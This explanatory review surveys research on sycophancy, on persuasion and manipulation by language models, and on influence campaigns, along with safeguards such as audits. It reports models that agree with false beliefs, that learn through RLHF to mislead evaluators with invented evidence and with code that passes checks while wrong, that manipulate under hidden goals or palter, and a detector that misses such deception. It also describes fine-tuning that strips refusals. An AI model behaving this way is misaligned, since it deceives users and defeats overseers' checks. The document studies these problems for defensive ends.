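Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval, can strengthen this tendency.

Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The reward model then learns to give agreement a higher score, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

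Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores *g* points more than every correcting one, then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β*g*)

When β*g* is 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. When β*g* is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score higher and β*g* is −1, agreement falls to 8%. A model that starts out nearly certain of the facts changes much less. If it agreed 1% of the time before training, a β*g* of 1 would raise that to 2.7%.

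Raters don't have to prefer corrections in most comparisons for the reward model to favour them. What matters, if the standard formula fits people's choices, is the average of the log-odds that they prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average is:

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

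The negative result means that corrections score higher on average. A few very clear corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions, added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger set of drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Approval training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

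Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy grows more when people rate answers to their own questions than when independent raters judge those answers. They haven't tested this, but it matters for fact-checking tools, because a thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people whose beliefs the tool is supposed to check.

Questions of value may have no correct answer for training to reward. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model should still change its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user keeps insisting. Raters usually score one reply at a time, and when a user has complained, they tend to prefer the reply that ends the complaint. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The researchers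 acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason. An AI facilitator that gives in to insistence could favour whichever group member pushed hardest.

### More approval without more correct answers

A sycophantic reply confirms what someone already believes. Approval training could also teach a model to convince people of wrong answers they didn't believe before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now obsolete.

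One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The team trained it with either a reward model built for this task or a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked programs. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check its work.

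| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong.

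However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the story experiment. During training, the model saw only a short opening of each story, too little to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Training therefore couldn't reward the model for finding the right answer, only for sounding as if it had.

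When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

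Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because busy human raters can't check long documents either. But the original paper didn't explain this and described its training as standard. The story results are better evidence about training on approval from people who can't check the answers than about training on approval in general. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on feedback from users has already caused this in real products.

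### Adding persuasion in stages

If particular stages of training make a model persuasive, a developer might be able to leave them out. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested it after each one. They started with a version already altered to refuse less often.

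The researchers first trained the model on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, then on persuasive arguments from an Anthropic dataset. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to favour the one that had changed people's minds more. Each of 835 Americans then read texts from one source on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Every text except the neutral ones was tailored to the reader's profile.

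| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive arguments too | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference training too | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments had a modest effect (*d* = 0.30), and preference training added almost nothing detectable (*d* = 0.03). These last two stages used the same dataset, so the model may have had little left to learn in preference training. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, imitating persuasive conversations added little and selection by a reward model added much more. The difference may arise because a model trained on conspiracy pages had more to gain from seeing well-made arguments.

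The conspiracy stage was mainly meant to make the model obey. Even the altered Llama sometimes refused to make a text more persuasive, and training on the conspiracy pages overcame this. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore removed refusals and added persuasive skill in separate steps. But they didn't test a model trained only on the persuasive arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how much that training would do by itself.

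The GPT-4 result is surprising because GPT-4 also had a persuasive prompt and the readers' profiles, and similar models have changed people's minds with a single message in other experiments. The comparisons between stages are safer to use, but the team didn't preregister its plan, and the data violated assumptions of the main statistical analysis. The team also didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the same training would have made the model better at explaining true things.

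### Manipulative language and changed minds

Google DeepMind measured propensity and effect separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but instructed it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

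Another language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attacks on other groups. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't.

Despite this difference, the two versions had no detectably different effect on people's views about policy or their willingness to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. But the manipulation instructions made people more likely to strengthen an existing view about investments and to reverse their preference between supplements. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether cues caused those differences.

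People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it made them doubt their surroundings or attacked other groups. These correlations don't show what caused the changes. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The two measures probably diverged partly because both versions could still present a one-sided selection of facts, which often persuades people without any of the eight cues. If so, a developer could remove most of the appeals to fear and guilt and leave the model about as persuasive. That would be an improvement if the model was arguing honestly. But the eight cues don't include paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, so a model could score well on this test and still palter.

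### What would survive a new operator

Rewarding accuracy instead of approval removes much of the incentive to sound right. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained directly on correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, and training on outcomes has improved forecasting models without using human approval as the reward. Such training shouldn't make honest explanations worse where someone can check the answers. But it offers little protection against a new operator, because an accurate model can still argue for a falsehood when instructed to, and more factual knowledge gives it more true statements to mislead with. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can also retrain it on a different reward.

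Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of *g* points would cancel the advantage of agreeing and bring agreement back to 20%. The correction wouldn't lower agreement further, because it aims only to stop training from making sycophancy worse. They haven't tested this exact correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy. The developer has to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

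Refusals can survive a change of instructions, as GPT-5.2's mostly did in the conspiracy experiments. They are much less secure in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dalmiere and colleagues overcame Llama's remaining refusals just by training it on the conspiracy pages. Refusals can also hinder honest work, such as showing a student the best case for a mistaken theory or supplying both sides of an argument map. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a contested question has only declined to take part, which doesn't help anyone understand the disagreement.

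Unlearning persuasive technique would target the capability itself. A developer could probably train out guilt trips and false urgency without making explanations worse, but the DeepMind results suggest that this might not make the model much less persuasive. Training out the ability to find facts that answer a person's doubts would reduce persuasion more, but it would also ruin a fact-checker. None of these experiments tried either kind of unlearning. With open weights, someone could try to restore the technique using a set of persuasive arguments like the one Dalmiere and colleagues used. They could also leave the model unchanged and have a reward model choose among its drafts, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with a small Llama.

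A related kind of training appears to make models harder to persuade, rather than less persuasive to people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method cut scores for shifts of opinion by up to 62.36% without reducing general ability. The training might help an AI judge resist a dishonest debater, but a judge also has to change its mind when the argument is good.

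A company can check a model's replies before users see them. If the company runs the check on its own computers, an operator who only writes the model's instructions can't switch it off, but someone running an open model can leave the check out. A filter like DeepMind's could catch threats and false urgency, but it might also block an honest warning that a fake cancer cure is dangerous.

A detector that checks a model's internal activity instead of its words may miss the deception that approval training produces, even if it has caught deception that researchers planted deliberately. Wen and colleagues trained such a detector, and it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to write flawed code. But it did little better than guessing on the team's own programming model, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training.

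Restricting access keeps the weights from outsiders, so they can't retrain the model to undo the other measures. Those who can use the model still get explanations as good as before, though honest researchers and small fact-checking groups may be unable to adapt it. People can also turn to open models, which one company's restrictions don't cover. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its use in late 2025. Restricting access also doesn't stop the company itself from using its model to manipulate people.

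## Does building these tools early help if persuasion improves with them?

If training can't stop people from turning an open model into a persuader, those who want better public reasoning could try to get good tools into wide use first. But this plan is much less attractive if the work that produces a fact-checker also produces a persuader.

### Fears and hopes

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) feared that AI would improve persuasion faster than people could learn to resist it. Software that talks to millions of people can learn from each conversation what works on similar people, while earlier propagandists relied on slow and noisy signals. He thought groups would also use such tools on their own members, leaving fewer and stronger ideologies. But he expected gradual change, with "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He also considered whether the correct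 side would win more often if every side had good software for making arguments, but thought this unlikely because the internet hadn't had that effect.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Beth Barnes explains that persuasion might improve early because conversations are short and developers can ask people right afterwards what they believe. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. At that rate, the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to train their reward model would cost about $190,000. Building a persuader on top of an existing model may therefore be cheap. Barnes still thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as great as the danger from AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended.

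One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the important measure is the ratio of persuasive skill to the other skills that shape the future. Otherwise, the reader argued, we should worry about education too, since it makes people better at arguing. The reader still wanted caution, because AI could change the ratio suddenly. Timing also matters, because if persuasion improves this year and people's ability to check claims takes three years to catch up, a lot could go wrong before the ratio returns to where it began.

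Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, is more optimistic that effort now can shift AI towards giving people advice they can rightly trust. His 2024 essay for Forethought proposed asymmetric persuasion, a persuasive advantage for true claims. Experiments can measure something close to this advantage. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the truth constraint raised the ratio of GPT-4o's correcting effect to its misleading effect from 1.1 to 2.4 without a new model.

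Finnveden gives two reasons to start early. First, institutions take years to earn a reputation, and the first good institution may keep its advantage. Second, in many disputes nobody yet knows which side the results of AI methods will support, so opponents might agree now to take those results seriously. Once the results are known, the losing side will have a reason to call the methods unreliable.

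### Changing the order of products

Funding a general model brings forward both the fact-checking tools and the persuasion tools that need it. But a working tool also needs other inputs, and those for one kind of tool can be ready before those for the other.

In its 2026 essay on automated research, Forethought argues that model quality was the main constraint two years earlier, but that existing models could now support many useful tools that haven't been built. As AI takes over more research and programming, Forethought expects the scarce inputs to become computing power, adoption, trust, and reliable ways to check whether a tool's answers are true.

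Fact-checking shows which of these inputs an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion, would also need:

| Input | Fact-checker | Influence operation |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Needs one for new claims | Uses one to write and translate |
| Search for evidence | Essential | Useful for finding misleading truths |
| Claims that people have already checked | Needs them to test its accuracy | Can do without them |
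| Data on what changes people's minds | Can do without it | Very useful |
| Audience | Needs readers who have a question | Needs followers, or many fake accounts |
| Trust | Has to earn it | Can borrow or fake it |

Money spent on fact-checked claims and accuracy tests does little for an influence operation, which only needs to know whether people believed or shared its posts. Better search helps both reasoning tools and influence operations. Collecting data on what changes people's minds is the most dangerous investment, because a fact-checking company that records users' beliefs before and after each answer is gathering the data needed to train a persuasive model.

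Some research that sounds protective has the same problem. Finnveden recommends Tom Davidson's proposed method for training AI to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Such a system could warn readers about these arguments, but propagandists could also use it to choose which ones to make.

A funder can probably change which products arrive first, even though the underlying abilities arrive together. This is an inference from what each product needs, and nobody has tested it by funding one set of inputs and observing the effect on the other.

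The head start from building these tools early may not last. Forethought points out that a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge to build, and responsible groups tend to have more of both. If AI can do that work, the main requirement will be computing power, which propagandists can also buy. Forethought concludes that this makes such tools more urgent, but the same argument suggests that software written today could soon lose its value.

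In the 2024 essay, Finnveden recommends choosing durable projects that more computing power won't solve by default and that companies have little reason to pursue. Some inputs also take human time that automation can't shorten much. For example, Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements about what wise decisions look like and recording how researchers discuss their work. Competitors who arrive later also can't quickly produce a public record of accuracy over several years.

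### What influence operations have done with language models

OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned for misusing ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's 2026 reports give more detail on how many people such campaigns reached, and rate each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 is activity on one platform that doesn't spread, Category 3 involves several platforms and some real audiences, and Category 4 means that mainstream media have carried the material. The scale measures spread, not whether anyone changed their mind.

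The cases below come from three 2026 OpenAI publications: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Campaign | Measured reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
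| Articles criticising the US and its allies in Africa, likely from Russia | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for the Russian network Rybar | One tweet with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
| Fake experts and a "sovereignty index", promoted from Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Comments and cartoons on US technology policy, likely from China | Little or no engagement | 1 |

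An earlier OpenAI report, described by The Decoder, rated no operation above Category 2. The higher ratings since then don't show that AI-written propaganda has become more convincing. The two campaigns in Category 4 reached that rating by placing articles on news sites, and Rybar already had about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel.

Rybar's posts also provide a rough natural experiment. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. That is a difference of about 2,600 times in views and 725 times in followers. The tweets weren't identical, but audience size probably explains most of the difference in views.

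Refusals slowed one campaign very little, if at all. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Even so, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

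Operators also use models for administrative work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes requests for code to automate logins and manage accounts across several platforms. Such code makes an operation cheaper to run but doesn't make its messages more persuasive.

These reports are a partial record. OpenAI can see what operators type into ChatGPT but not what they do with other models, so an operation run entirely on an open model might never appear, and the reports may mainly cover the clumsier campaigns. OpenAI also has a stake in some of the subjects. For example, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a likely Chinese campaign that blamed AI data centres, which OpenAI depends on, for higher electricity prices. But OpenAI reports that it found no evidence of meaningful spread, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat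 would be unlikely to do.

### Why campaigns persuade so few people

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, since mass persuasion is hard with any tool. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, yet studies of advertising and campaign contact mostly find tiny effects. The paper cites Kalla and Broockman's combined analysis of 40 field experiments, in which the average effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections was zero. Nine new experiments on personal contact by Kalla and Broockman also averaged zero.

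Repeating adverts didn't help much either. Aggarwal and colleagues aimed an average of 754 adverts over eight months at each of about 1.7 million persuadable voters, and found only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or views of the candidates.

The 2024 elections fit this view. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. There were attempts, such as automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and went to as many as 20,000 New Hampshire voters.

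One reply is that these findings are mostly about adverts and brief contact, while a chatbot can hold a long conversation with each voter. Barnes argues that persuasion used to be limited by how many hours people could spend talking to each other, and that AI companions might eventually influence their users as much as an opinionated partner does. The large immediate effects that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in 2026 support part of this argument, but they mostly faded within months, and no participant talked to the same chatbot every day for a year.

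Scams offer some evidence from outside the lab. In one case from OpenAI's February report, adverts for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men to pay for "tasks". The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. Personal conversation may have worked where mass posting failed, but the targets had already responded to an advert, and people did much of the persuading.

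Researchers could also be missing effects in smaller elections. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an effort to collect AI-generated material directly from campaigns, partly because reporting had concentrated on fake videos of national politicians. Some researchers expect AI to matter more in races for lower offices. Their expectation is a reason to gather data, but it doesn't yet show that the sceptics are wrong.

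Easier persuasion could also change who has influence without changing many minds overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues as saying that powerful groups could gain even more influence, or that small charities and activists could compete with them more easily. The Rybar tweets suggest that an audience is harder to get than good text. If so, people who already have large audiences may gain the most.

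The sceptical evidence also suggests limits to what better tools can achieve. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but hardly affect how people feel about candidates or how they intend to vote. Funding a fact-checking tool is therefore unlikely to change election results, though the tool may still leave people better informed.

### When a trusted tool becomes the channel

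Most influence operations lack a trusted source that many people consult, which is what a successful fact-checker would be. A simple calculation shows why this matters:

voters moved = share of voters reached × share of those who switch

If an influence operation gets 0.5% of voters into a long conversation and 2% of them switch sides, it changes 0.01% of votes. If someone secretly redirected a tool that 40% of voters use, and 2% of those users switched sides, 0.8% of votes would change, enough to decide a close election. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a popular tool's reach makes up for a small effect on each user.

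People often change their beliefs when they trust the source. Simon and Altay give the example of Queen Elizabeth II's death, which people quickly accepted because they trusted the journalists reporting it. Some propagandists evidently understand this. The Russian campaign with the "sovereignty index" built a website for a supposed expert institute in Israel and filled it with real scholarship that it falsely attributed. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

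Barnes describes how an AI assistant could gain a user's trust, honestly at first. It answers everyday questions well, and the user can check those answers, so the user also believes it about things they can't check. Eventually the user reads only the assistant's summaries of the news, and whoever controls the assistant decides what they include. Finnveden adds that users may ask assistants to shield them from arguments they find repugnant, including some that are correct, and so lose the chance to change their minds.

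Forethought calls a related danger trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool seem more trustworthy, so an early tool can keep its position after better ones appear. The tool's owner may have a political agenda, or the tool may just be mediocre and recommend itself over its rivals.

This is a serious objection to promoting tools early. Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, so people who worry about lock-in would only leave it to others by holding back. That is a good reason for careful builders to enter the market, but a weaker reason to encourage the public to adopt tools before anyone can test them well, because a builder with an agenda would also benefit from early adoption.

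### Keeping a trusted tool honest

Forethought recommends audits that let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure what it does. Community Notes provides some evidence that such audits find faults. Because X publishes the code and data, Truong and colleagues could simulate the system and find that it is vulnerable to hostile raters. But a ranking formula is much easier to inspect than a language model. Finnveden points out that a model's training data may be too valuable to publish and too large to check. A company could publish the short list of principles it trained the model to follow, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that it had used those principles in training.

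Most users will have to rely on someone else's judgement of an audit. Finnveden therefore wants several technically skilled institutions with different political loyalties to check the same claims, so that people on each side have an auditor they trust. An audit also covers a tool only as it was when it was audited, and the company can change the tool's instructions afterwards.

Public evaluation can be repeated after every change and doesn't require access to the model's internals. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests measuring how many of a chatbot's statements are false and whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. He also proposes testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to the chatbot about related questions. The last test is especially useful because it can catch paltering (misleading people with true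 statements), which a count of false claims would miss.

The evidence that publishing such results makes companies improve is weak. AI assistants' answers about BBC news improved between two published checks in 2025, but newer models might have done better anyway. A company could also train its chatbot to do well on a known test, so evaluators would need to keep some questions secret.

Forethought's remaining proposal is that organisations without a stake in the answers should build the tools, because a builder's interests can affect thousands of small design choices. It doesn't compare tools from such organisations with tools from companies, and it admits that well-funded builders with the right incentives may be hard to find. On Community Notes, for example, X's own AI writer overtook the volunteers' bots within a year. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that independent groups with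 less money focus on evaluation.

Those groups could test directly whether a developer's interests affect its tool's answers. Finnveden proposes asking a chatbot pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches on its developer's interests, and comparing how evasive the answers are and which sources they use. An evaluator might ask an AI company's chatbot how a new data centre would affect local electricity prices, and then ask the same about an aluminium smelter that uses as much power.
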